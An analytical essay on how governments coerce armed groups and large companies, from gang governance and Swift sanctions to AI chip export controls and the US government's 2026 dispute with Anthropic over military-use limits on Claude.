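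Because the areas were chosen at random, this study isolates the effect of the extra attention better than the other studies in Medellín and Congo could isolate the effects they examined. The attention was intense but came only from civilians, and gang members told the researchers that they considered city staff harmless and worried mainly about the police. The experiment shows that a city can spend two years on civilian outreach without weakening a gang's control, but it didn't test the effect of a lasting increase in policing.

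### Stealing in the laboratory

Laboratory games leave out the history and drug money found in field cases. Players can usually put their resources into producing, stealing or defending. Suppose two players have ten tokens each. Each token spent on production earns a dollar, each token spent on stealing takes two dollars from the other player, and each token spent on defence blocks one token of stealing. If both only produce, each earns $10. If one switches four tokens to stealing, she gets $14 and her victim gets $2. If both put four tokens into defence and the rest into production, neither can profit by stealing, but each earns only $6. Both would earn more if they agreed not to steal or defend, but each could then earn still more by breaking the agreement.

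In one such experiment without a government, some players became producers and others predators, about as theory predicted. The researchers then added a player acting as the government, whose job was to make producers as well off as possible. Theft disappeared, although players still spent a lot of time on defence. This supports Hobbes's view that an enforcer can end theft, but it does not address Locke's worry about bad rulers, because the researchers gave the government good intentions.

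In *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, Smith, Skarbek and Wilson let players form protective groups, as in Nozick's story of how a state might arise. Group members could pool their resources to produce, plunder or defend. Players who could form groups did not cooperate more than players who had to act alone, and may have fought more. This gives no support to the idea that protective groups bring peace by themselves. It doesn't refute Nozick, because he expected protective agencies to fight before one won or they agreed on a common court.

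*Competition or Collusion*, another experiment that Wilson worked on, divided players into elites and peasants. Elites with limited access to the peasants fought each other much less than those with wide access, but took more tribute. Peasants can therefore be worse off when their rulers are at peace, a possibility that the model of two generals with separate monopolies leaves out.

The players in such games are mostly students, who usually earn a few tens of dollars at most, and nobody can hurt them. The experiments can show that a particular rule changes behaviour when everything else stays the same, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often people facing real guns would fight.

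### When more state means less gang

The border study suggests that gangs govern more where the state is closer, and the city's experiment suggests that they don't react at all. The difference in treatment can explain most of this disagreement. The borders changed people's distance from police stations for three decades, while in the experiment the city sent in social workers and psychologists for less than two years.

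More state presence *can* push armed groups out. Blattman and colleagues cite evidence that military action combined with public services has weakened rural insurgents, who may depend less on income from one place. El Salvador's mass arrests also weakened its gangs, though that was not a controlled study. A state probably crowds out private coercion when it can remove the people who use it, or when those people have little income to defend. A state that can only raid armed groups gives them reasons to keep order, or to plunder if they expect to lose the territory anyway.

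Blattman and colleagues suggest that legalising marijuana or treating addicts could weaken gang rule by cutting off the gangs' money, but warn that a gang with no drug trade to protect has less reason to treat its neighbours well.

None of these studies covered a large legal company. A combo needs its own enforcers partly because it can't ask a judge to protect its drug corner, whereas a company can take its disputes to court and so has much less reason to build its own force. Companies sometimes police themselves to keep regulators away, which resembles a gang keeping its street quiet, but the Medellín results can't show how often that works.

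Most rich states are also better than Congo or Colombia at removing armed rivals, so the finding that gangs govern more near police stations probably doesn't apply in most parts of rich states. The finding about coltan and gold may be more relevant, because rich governments find it easier to tax what they can see. A tax inspector can find a company's factory more easily than profits it has moved to a subsidiary abroad. But the inspector can demand the company's accounts and take it to court if it lies, which nobody at a Congolese roadblock could do to a miner who had hidden gold by swallowing it.

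## What happens when governments and firms collide

It is easy to underestimate governments' power over large companies because the two rarely fight openly. In *Crises reveal centralisation*, the Swedish researcher Stefan Schubert (2023) argued that governments are much more powerful than they look in ordinary years, and that two errors hide this. *Extrapolation from normalcy* is the assumption that whoever seems to have power now would also have it in an emergency. *Naive behaviourism about power* is judging power by official and easily visible acts, such as company investments and published policies. Someone who makes both errors sees companies launching products without much interference and concludes that no government could stop them.

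Schubert argued that governments leave companies alone in calm years largely because of liberal ideology, which they set aside when they think security is at stake. He pointed to the Second World War, when many governments took control of much of their economies, and to Covid. If governments held back because they couldn't control companies, emergencies would make much less difference. He also used Lukes's idea that weaker parties often hold back without anyone threatening them.

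He predicted that if the US government came to see AI progress as a security threat, it "wouldn't sit idly by", whether that progress came from an American company or from abroad. But he also expected companies to see an intervention coming and try to prevent it, by making their work look less threatening or by staying in close touch with officials, so a confrontation might never happen. This makes the prediction hard to refute, because an intervention would confirm it and a long period without one would still be consistent with it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the export-control directive of June 2026 test it most directly, but older clashes can show whether governments that intervene get what they want.

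| Clash | Demand | Threat | Firm's alternative | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US carmakers, 1942 | Stop making civilian cars | Legal penalties, no materials | Profitable military work | Production stopped | About two months |
| Montgomery Ward, 1944–45 | Extend a union contract | Seizure | Sue and wait | The government seized the company twice; the chairman never agreed | 21 months |
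| US steel companies, 1952 | Keep the mills running under government control | Seizure | Sue | The companies won | 55 days |
| Shops and restaurants, 2020 | Close | Fines, loss of licences | Few had one | Nearly all closed | Days |
| Ant Group, 2020–23 | Accept supervision like a bank's | Loss of its share sale and licences | None in China | Ant complied and its founder gave up control | 10 days to stop the sale, 32 months to the final fine |
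| Meta and Manus, 2026 | Undo a purchase | Never made public | Defy Beijing from abroad | Meta gave Manus up | Over three months |
| X in Brazil, 2024 | Block accounts, name a representative | Fines, arrest, a ban | Leave Brazil | X complied | 39 days of ban |
| Meta in Canada, since 2023 | Pay news publishers | Fines | Drop the news | Meta pays nothing | Over three years so far |

### Soldiers in a department store

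After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US government ended civilian car production in about two months. Carmakers had resisted deep cuts for most of that year, when they were selling more than three million cars. Officials could now deny them steel and rubber, but they could also offer military contracts with a more or less assured profit, and the government paid for most of the new war factories. We therefore can't learn much from the carmakers' obedience about how well threats alone would have worked.

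In January 1944 the National War Labor Board told Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and department-store company in Chicago, to extend its contract with a union. The company's chairman, Sewell Avery, refused. In April President Roosevelt ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize the company's Chicago premises, and two soldiers sent to enforce the order carried the 70-year-old Avery out of his office. The government returned the property in May, after the workers had voted for the union. Avery still would not sign, so in December the Army took over the company's premises in seven cities and stayed until October 1945.

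The Army could remove Avery but not make him cooperate. He told his managers not to help the officers, and he still had not accepted the board's terms when the Army left. A district judge ruled in January 1945 that the wartime seizure law did not cover a retailer, but an appeals court disagreed in June. The Supreme Court never settled the question because the government returned the property first.

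In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills a few hours before workers were due to strike over pay. The companies had refused to raise wages unless the government let them raise prices. They sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that the president could not seize the mills without authority from Congress. Truman returned them the same day. The workers then struck for 53 days, and the companies got a bigger price rise than Truman had first offered.

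This case is hard to reconcile with Schubert's argument. Truman thought national security was at stake and had an army at war, yet he obeyed judges who had no soldiers to enforce their ruling. Congress could have authorized him to seize the mills, as it had with war plants in 1943, but it had considered and rejected a similar power in 1947. So the American state had the power to seize the steel industry, but the president could not use it without Congress.

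### Closing the bars

Covid seems to be better evidence for Schubert, though it is weaker than it first looks. In March 2020 American governors closed restaurants, gyms and cinemas, and nearly all the owners complied within days. Few of them would have believed a year earlier that a governor could do this so quickly. But many customers were staying at home anyway, and Congress soon lent small businesses about 800 billion dollars and forgave most of it.

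The orders also fell mainly on businesses that had no way to resist. In May 2020 Elon Musk reopened Tesla's California car factory against a county order and threatened to move the company's headquarters to another state. The county agreed to a reopening plan within days, though it had already been discussing a date with the company. The owner of a single restaurant could not make such a threat. Courts also limited this emergency power. In the same month, Wisconsin's supreme court threw out the state's stay-at-home order.

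### Ant and Manus

Ant Group runs Alipay, a payment app with about a billion users in China. In October 2020 its founder, Jack Ma, gave a speech complaining that Chinese banks lent like pawnshops and that regulators stifled innovation. Ant was about to sell roughly $34 billion of shares, which would have been a world record. Ten days after the speech, and two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, and that July regulators fined it 7.1 billion yuan (nearly $1 billion).

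Ant could not escape Chinese regulators by moving abroad, because its licences, staff and customers were almost all in China. The regulators also had a reasonable case for intervening. Ant arranged enormous numbers of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of the lending on its own books, which left banks with most of the risk. Jack Ma's speech probably affected the timing of the rules more than their content.

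China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) describes how the AI start-up Manus tried to leave China. Manus raised 75 million dollars in a round led by the American investor Benchmark in May 2025, then closed its Chinese offices, laid off employees and moved to Singapore. Meta bought it that December for more than 2 billion dollars. China's planning agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase, although Meta had maintained that the deal was legal.

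Meta obeyed, and by June 2026 it had cut Manus off from its data systems, while Manus's founders were looking for a billion dollars to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). In August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again and would delete some of the data users had created since the purchase. The founders were back in charge by early September, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026). Ownership was still unsettled, and the Chinese technology company Tencent might become the largest shareholder.

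Meta and Manus both gave way to Beijing, although Meta is based in the United States and Manus in Singapore. Their reasons aren't obvious. Meta may not have wanted to risk its revenue from Chinese advertisers, who brought it about 18 billion dollars in 2024, roughly a ninth of its total, even though China blocks Facebook. Manus's founders presumably also wanted to be able to go home to China.

### Brazil bans X

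In 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a judge on Brazil's Supreme Court, ordered Musk's social network X to block accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. X refused, and the court began fining it 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. ABC News' *Elon Musk's X is back in Brazil after its suspension* reports X's claim that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. X withdrew its staff in August. Brazilian law requires foreign companies to have a local representative, so Moraes gave X 24 hours to name one. He banned X on 30 August.

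In his written vote defending the ban on X, Moraes (2024) called the earlier fines and warnings totally useless. His order required internet providers to block X and set a fine of 50,000 reais a day for anyone who evaded the block. It also required Apple and Google to remove the X app and the VPN apps people use to evade such blocks, but he suspended this part the same day.

X had withdrawn its staff from Brazil, but Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company, still had about 150,000 subscribers there. Moraes treated the two companies as one group and froze Starlink's accounts, which some of his fellow judges reportedly thought excessive. The government then collected 18.35 million reais from the two companies' accounts, according to JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024). Starlink at first refused to block X for its subscribers but complied two days later.

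X then blocked the accounts, paid the rest of the fines and reappointed the representative who had resigned in August. Moraes lifted the ban on 8 October. Musk could easily afford the fines, which CBS News put at about 5.2 million dollars. The ban cost X far more, because Brazil was its third-largest market, with between 20 and 40 million users.

X is still available in Brazil, and in March 2026 Moraes closed a criminal investigation of Musk at the prosecutor-general's request. Brazil's courts are now in disputes with other platforms. Before the runoff election of 25 October 2026, the electoral court (TSE) gave Meta 17 orders about how it distributed and labelled political content. The court found that Meta had complied late and only in part (*Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000*). After the election, it fined Meta 7.5 million reais (Maia, 2026, *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por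 descumprir decisão sobre eleições*), or about 1.3 million dollars, which Meta takes in within a few minutes. On 16 December, the Supreme Court will hear four appeals about platforms' liability for users' posts, with Google and Facebook among the appellants (Mann, 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court Sets Dec 16 Tech Case*).

### Meta drops the news in Canada

Canada's Online News Act of 2023 required Meta and Google to pay publishers for news on their platforms. It applied only to platforms that carried news, so Meta stopped carrying news in August 2023. Meta said that news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds. Google had more to lose, since removing news would make its search engine much worse. It agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year and received an exemption. The Canadian government stopped advertising on Facebook and Instagram, to little effect.

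Facebook had also blocked news in Australia in 2021. It restored the news after about a week, once the government had softened its bill, and then signed deals with some publishers. In Canada, the block has lasted more than three years. It was still in force on 4 November 2026, as Murray (2026) reported in *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook’s news blackout remains*.

A deal favouring Meta may be close. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026), an unnamed official told Politico that Meta had offered to restore news, pursue commercial deals with publishers and fund two jobs at the body that distributes Google's money, in exchange for an exemption from the act. The proposal was part of wider trade talks with the United States, which collapsed in August. Canada's culture minister refused to discuss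 the proposal.

Meta's head of public policy in Canada said in November that she hoped the trade talks would bring news back to Meta's platforms by the end of the year. Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, suspected that she said so publicly to pressure the government. Meanwhile, Canada's broadcasting regulator had gone 290 days without acting on a complaint that some news still appears on Meta's platforms, according to howardalaw (2026) in *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act*, a blog post very hostile to Meta.

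### What helps each side

Although Brazil and Canada have economies of similar size, Brazil won and Canada has not, mostly because X had more to lose by refusing than Meta did. X could refuse Moraes only by giving up the Brazilian market, whereas Meta could avoid the Canadian law by giving up one kind of post and keeping its Canadian users and advertisers. Canada could have threatened to ban Facebook, but millions of Canadians use it to keep in touch with their families, so a ban would probably have been very unpopular.

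Even a weak state can win if the company's property cannot move. Mali's government does not control large parts of its own country. In a dispute over taxes and mining rules, it jailed four employees of the Canadian mining company Barrick in late 2024, and a few weeks later it flew about three tonnes of Barrick's gold away by helicopter. Barrick settled in November 2025, reportedly for some 430 million dollars. Ecuador's courts, by contrast, held the oil company Chevron liable for 9.5 billion dollars over pollution in the Amazon. Chevron had hardly any assets left in Ecuador and has not paid. (An American judge found that lawyers for the other side had won by fraud, which also made it harder to collect the money abroad.)

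When a middling state confronts a company, a stronger state may take the company's side. President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada in June 2025 over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax within two days. The next month he announced a 50% tariff on many Brazilian goods, partly because of court orders against American platforms, and his government imposed sanctions on the Brazilian Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes. Moraes did not back down, and the United States lifted the sanctions in December.

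Strong states can get changes that companies don't extend to users in other countries. In August 2026 Meta ended a California trial over teenagers' addiction to social media with a settlement worth up to 18 billion US dollars. It promised safety features, including a two-hour daily limit that users can turn off only with a parent's permission. Karadeglija (2026) reported in *New child safety measures Meta pledged in U.S. settlement* that, according to a spokesperson, the changes were specific to the United States, so Canadian teenagers who use the same apps will not get them.

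Governments also had more success making a company stop something than getting its managers to help. Soldiers can close a warehouse, but they struggle to run a mail-order business when its chairman has told employees to ignore them. Going to court can help a company even if it eventually loses, because the delay may outlast the war or election that made the government's demand urgent.

Schubert therefore seems right that governments can do much more to companies than calm years suggest, but his argument is weaker as a prediction that they will succeed. The US government could probably stop an AI company's work quickly if it had a clear law behind it. Making unwilling engineers do good work would be harder, and a president without support from Congress might lose in court, as Truman did.

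### The fights that never start

All these cases are unusual, because somebody refused to give in. A company that expects to lose normally complies early, and nobody writes about it. Suppose a government makes 100 demands in a year, and companies quietly accept 80, fight 20 and win half of those fights. Newspapers will report that the government loses half the time, although it got its way on 90 of its 100 demands.

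The bias can also make governments look stronger than they are, because ministers avoid making demands they expect to fail. If fear of losing investment stopped the same government from making another 100 demands, it got what it wanted in only 90 cases out of 200. George Priest and Benjamin Klein similarly argued in 1984 that legal disputes with an obvious winner tend to settle, so the ones that reach trial are a poor guide to the rest.

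Google and Meta received orders to block accounts in Brazil at the same time as X and obeyed them, according to A Gazeta do Acre's *Primeira Turma do STF tem unanimidade para suspensão do X no Brasil* (2024). Brazil had already suspended the messaging app Telegram in 2022 for refusing to comply, and restored it after it named a representative and met the court's demands, as Congresso em Foco reported. X usually complies with government orders elsewhere. The prosecutor whose opinion Moraes quoted cited a news report that X had carried out hundreds of removal orders from India and Turkey without complaint. In 2024 X disclosed that governments had made 72,703 removal requests and that it had acted on about 71% of them.

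In June 2023 Musk said that Twitter (now X) had to obey local governments because they would otherwise shut it down and arrest its staff, but fourteen months later he defied Brazil. Like Sewell Avery, he had strong political views and enough control over his company to act on them. A board of cautious directors would probably have given in to Moraes in April, and Brazil would not have banned X.

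## Coercion through payment systems, chips and platforms

Brazil could ban X only inside Brazil, but the United States can often make companies comply in other countries. European banks have stopped serving Iran because of American penalties, and in 2020 a Taiwanese firm stopped making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. The banks and the chipmaker relied on dollars or technology that the US government could withhold.

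### How a network gets a hub

*Weaponised Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) attributes this power to the shape of the networks that carry money, data and goods. Suppose 11,000 banks need to send one another payment instructions. Connecting every pair directly would take about 60 million links, while a central service needs only 11,000. Once most banks use one service, a new bank will join the same one, and a rival has to persuade many banks to switch together. Banks that only want cheap messages therefore create, without planning to, a point where a government could block those messages.

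A government with authority over such a hub can watch what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the *panopticon effect*, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could see every cell. The government can also shut others out of the hub, which they call the *chokepoint effect*. Shutting a country out of the hub does more damage than closing one's own market to it. If only American banks refused Iranian business, Iran could turn to German ones, but an Iranian bank cut off from the hub has trouble reaching any foreign bank.

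The government also needs suitable laws and agencies. American companies carried much of the world's internet traffic in the 2000s, and the National Security Agency collected a good deal of it. But American officials rarely tried to cut other countries off. They had little legal authority to order technology companies to do so, and they thought an open internet served American interests.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected several competing hubs, with imbalances that would shrink over time. Farrell and Newman's two cases, bank messages and the internet, contradicted this expectation. Many people had considered both networks decentralised, so they are a reasonable test, but two networks are too few to show how common hubs are. Farrell and Newman accept that the oil market, for example, has too many sellers to have a single point of control.

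### Swift and Iran

Swift is a bank-owned cooperative that carries payment instructions but not the money itself. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system owned by the New York bank now called Citibank. They put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London.

Swift at first refused to help governments. In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked for its records, and Swift declined, arguing that it was like a telephone company. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury demanded its data by subpoena. The demand was especially hard to refuse because Swift kept a copy of its records in Virginia. For years, Swift secretly helped the Treasury trace terrorists' money.

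The cut-off of Iran went as follows:

1. In January 2012 an American campaign group wrote to Swift, accusing it of helping Iran to finance a nuclear weapons programme.
2. On 2 February a US Senate committee approved wording that would let the government punish Swift if it kept serving Iranian banks.
3. In March the European Union (EU), under American pressure and with worries of its own, banned messaging services for the Iranian banks on its sanctions list.
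4. Swift (2012) announced that the decision forced it to act, and on 17 March it disconnected some 30 banks, according to DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012).
5. Iran made reconnection a priority in nuclear talks. It accepted limits on its programme in July 2015, and many of the banks were back on the network from January 2016.
6. In May 2018 President Trump left the deal and threatened new penalties. The EU objected, but in November Swift suspended some Iranian banks anyway.
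7. In September 2025 the EU restored its own sanctions. It relisted Iran's central bank and several other big banks, as Baker McKenzie's *Sanctions on Iran Reinstated Following Triggering of JCPOA Snapback by E3* describes, and Steptoe's *The EU Reimposes Nuclear-Related Sanctions on Iran* notes that European firms may again not supply listed parties with messaging services.

Iran wanted its banks reconnected, but an oil embargo began at about the same time as the first cut-off from Swift, so nobody can say how much the cut-off contributed to the deal. After 2018 similar pressure failed, and Iran enriched more uranium than before. Governments that control a chokepoint can reliably hurt a target, but the target may still refuse to comply.

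The suspension in November 2018 also fits the theory poorly. Farrell and Newman thought the United States might struggle to act alone against united European opposition, because Swift is mainly in Europe. Swift says it must obey EU law and can't choose whose sanctions to follow, but EU law did not require that suspension, and the EU had forbidden European companies to comply with the restored American sanctions. Swift called the step regrettable and said it was protecting the stability of the financial system. It more likely acted because Washington could have punished its directors and the banks they worked for, nearly all of which needed dollars.

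### Who can cut off an AI company's supplies

Edward Fishman, a former American sanctions official, argues that a country needs a near monopoly, not just a market lead, to control a chokepoint. Several stages of the AI supply chain come close to that standard.

| Stage | Who dominates it | Governments with authority |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, with over 85% of the market | United States |
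| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands; the United States through American parts |
| Making the chips | TSMC, for nearly all of the most advanced | Taiwan; the United States through American tools |
| Memory for AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea; the United States |
| Renting out computing power | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with about 60% of the market | United States |
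| Refining rare earths, which many electronic parts need | Chinese firms, with about 90% | China |

The United States appears in five of the six rows, though it makes few of the most advanced chips. It regulates chips made abroad through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to a chip if certain American software or equipment went into making it.

Since October 2022 the US government has used this reach to keep the best AI chips, and the tools for making them, away from China. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study that looks back to the West's Cold War export controls, reports that Chinese chipmakers ran short of equipment and got limited numbers of usable chips. The controls did not stop Chinese AI from advancing. Singh and Reuel note that the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that performed about as well as OpenAI's best at a fraction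 of the cost. DeepSeek had trained it on Nvidia chips designed to stay just inside the first version of the limits.

US policy on chip exports has also changed several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued worldwide licensing rules for AI chips, and four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce them. That December Trump said Nvidia could sell one of its better chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25% of the revenue.

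### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), issued a rule to close this route, which took effect on 19 November. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre supplying "significant" computing power to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries. The same applies to customers from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo.

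"Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance, at one data centre or across several linked ones. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the limit is about 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained the model underlying its January 2025 release on 2,048 chips with the same score, 2.7 times the limit. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips for much ordinary work, but not enough to train a large model quickly.

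Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". If the data centre were Malaysian and its customer Chinese, Washington would have little direct authority over either. The threat is still credible because the owner will want more American chips next year.

The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because someone might pass them on to China. Buyers headquartered in the United States are largely exempt. The rule formally repeals most of the Biden system, including a control on exporting the internal parameters of AI models. In June, however, the government had used a separate directive to restrict foreigners' access to Anthropic's models.

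It is too early to measure the effects. Enforcement will depend on finding out who really owns each customer, and a seller who honestly doesn't know has not broken the rule.

### Countries with nothing to withhold

Brazil's courts forced X to comply with their orders in 2024, but a Brazilian company that wants to build an AI data centre now needs a licence from the US government. *Generative AI-Making and State-Making* (Wang, 2025) compares how the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore pursue "sovereign AI", which is AI developed with a country's own infrastructure, data and workers. A year later, two of these four countries were on the US licensing list.

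A French government commission admitted in 2024 that the country's lag in AI "undermines our sovereignty" (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024, *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*). Srivastava and Bullock also note that Nvidia presents its chips as essential to sovereign AI. A government that buys these chips can seize the computers in an emergency and run them under its own law, but it will still need American permission to buy more. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI.

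China is the only state that has forced the United States to back down in this kind of contest. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Weaponizing Interdependence* describes how China announced rare-earth controls in 2025 that threatened to shut down American car factories. The Trump administration then rolled back tariffs and narrowed some planned export restrictions. China had also stopped buying American farm goods, so the rare-earth controls were not the only pressure. Farrell and Newman (2025) wrote that the United States was now facing the methods it had used on others.

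The Netherlands and Taiwan have companies that nobody can replace, but both depend on the United States for their defence and have mostly restricted those companies' sales in line with American policy.

### Starlink over Crimea

In all these cases a company carried out a government's decision, but sometimes the company itself decides. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Elon Musk's SpaceX sent Starlink terminals within days, which helped the Ukrainian army stay in contact with its units. Months later Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage to Crimea so that sea drones could attack the Russian fleet there, and he refused because he feared escalation. The political analyst Ian Bremmer writes in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* that even the Pentagon could not change Musk's mind, and that an unelected billionaire had altered the course of a war.

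Musk gave a different account in 2023. He said American sanctions barred him from switching on the service in Crimea without the government's approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from the president. No such order is on public record. He therefore seems to have had a veto that his own government could have overridden but chose not to. The military effect was probably smaller than Bremmer suggests, since Ukrainian sea drones attacked the fleet's base at Sevastopol in October 2022.

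The refusal wasn't coercion either, because Musk demanded nothing and left Ukraine no worse off. Switching off coverage that soldiers already relied on would have been much more serious. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had ordered this during a Ukrainian offensive in September 2022, but SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Reuters also reported that American negotiators had warned Ukraine in early 2025 that it could lose Starlink if it didn't sign a deal over its minerals. Musk denied that report. If it is true, the US government was using a private company's service to coerce an ally.

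### The prosecutor's email

In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The United States responded in February 2025 by sanctioning the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in June that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft also said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. These statements are compatible with the report, since the official could have lost his account while the court kept its contract. They don't make clear whether Microsoft or the court closed the account.

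The pressure to close the account came from the US government, whoever closed it. An American who wilfully breaks such sanctions can go to prison for up to 20 years. Microsoft's only real choice was how broadly to read the order, and it seems to have read it narrowly. The United States later sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court. He told *Le Monde* that American companies had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France.

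Microsoft did act on its own that September. It cut an Israeli military intelligence unit off from some cloud services after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The unit reportedly planned to move its data to Amazon.

One way to tell a company's own power from a state's is to ask what the opposite decision would have cost the company.

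| Decision | Who wanted it | Cost of deciding otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Swift disconnects Iranian banks, 2012 | The EU and the United States | Breaking EU law |
| Swift suspends Iranian banks, 2018 | The United States | Probably American sanctions |
| No Starlink in Crimea, 2022 | Musk | By his account, breaking American sanctions |
| Khan loses his email, 2025 | The United States | Possible criminal charges |
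| Microsoft cuts off an Israeli unit, 2025 | Microsoft | Bad publicity and protests by staff |

Only the last case is clearly a company's own decision, and that customer could switch to a competitor. SpaceX had more power over Ukraine because no other satellite service was comparable to Starlink.

### Bremmer's technopolar world

In 2021 Bremmer argued that the world was becoming "technopolar", meaning that a few technology companies shaped it alongside states. He sketched three futures, two in which companies prevailed and one in which governments regained control of a divided internet.

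In his 2025 revision, Bremmer thinks companies have become more powerful because governments now rely on their satellites, cloud systems and AI. But governments have responded with export bans and industrial policy, and China has brought its technology companies under tight control. In the United States, Bremmer argues, some technology leaders who once wanted to escape the state now want to capture it. His main example is Musk, who spent nearly 300 million dollars helping Trump win in 2024 and then received sweeping authority over the federal government. Bremmer fears that state and corporate power will merge, with fewer checks on either.

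The cases here don't support his stronger statements. He writes that no government can move fast enough to control the companies that build advanced AI, but the US government has repeatedly decided which countries may have the chips, and the Chinese government made Meta give up Manus. The worry about states and companies merging is more persuasive, because a state that acts through Microsoft or Starlink can reach people whom its own officials could not.

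Musk's time in government, which tested whether a businessman could capture the state, ended soon after Bremmer wrote. Musk left in late May 2025 and fell out with Trump within days. On 5 June Trump threatened to cancel Musk's companies' government contracts, and Musk said SpaceX would retire the Dragon spacecraft, which NASA needed to take astronauts to the space station. Musk withdrew that threat within hours. Officials then reviewed SpaceX's contracts and, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, concluded that the government could not do without most of them, so Musk kept the business even though losing the president's favour had ended his authority in government.

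Singh and Reuel also reject the idea of a simple contest. They sort what states and AI companies do to each other into four kinds, with one main example of each:

- **Companies weaken states.** Russian agents used Facebook to interfere in the American election of 2016.
- **States weaken companies.** The EU can fine large platforms up to 6% of their yearly turnover (worldwide turnover, although the paper says turnover in the EU).
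- **Companies strengthen states.** DeepSeek censors subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, and reports link its models to surveillance.
- **States strengthen companies.** The Trump administration removed AI safety rules and backed Stargate, a plan to invest up to 500 billion dollars in American data centres.

This is useful as a checklist, but a single act can fit two categories. The November rule costs Nvidia sales, and it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local rivals in five countries. The Facebook example fits badly, since the Russian state acted through a foreign company that had not agreed to help. Singh and Reuel concede that they often can't tell whether a company meant to weaken a state, and that they have no way to measure changes in power.

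Srivastava and Bullock better explain why governments and AI companies keep cooperating and fighting at the same time. Governments want to control AI, which sets them against the companies, but they also want to use AI to govern, which requires the companies' help.

The world also looks more technopolar to those with no authority over the technology companies. The US president could probably have ordered Musk to switch on Starlink in Crimea, and Congress could let Microsoft serve whomever it likes. Ukraine's government could do neither, and it makes little practical difference to a judge in The Hague whether the US government or a company closed the account.

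## The US government against Anthropic in 2026

The US government has considerable authority over Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, and used it twice in 2026. In February it tried to shut the company out of government and defence work after Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI model, Claude, for everything the law allows. In June it restricted foreigners' access to two newer models, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic challenged the February measures in two courts, which have so far disagreed.

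### What Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), relying mostly on undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. They let officials use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

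In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every limit and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. He also thought existing surveillance law had not been written with AI in mind. If an agency may lawfully buy records of where millions of phones have been, it can follow a few hundred people with twenty analysts, but it could follow everyone with a good enough AI model. A clause allowing all lawful uses would permit that.

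On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic still refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence systems. He would also stop it from working with any agency or any partner of the department. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

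Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, since the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the designation treated it as a danger. That doesn't seem to follow, because an army can badly want a product and still distrust the firm that makes it. Hegseth's remarks at the meeting are better evidence of his purpose. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and said nothing about the model being unsafe or open to tampering.

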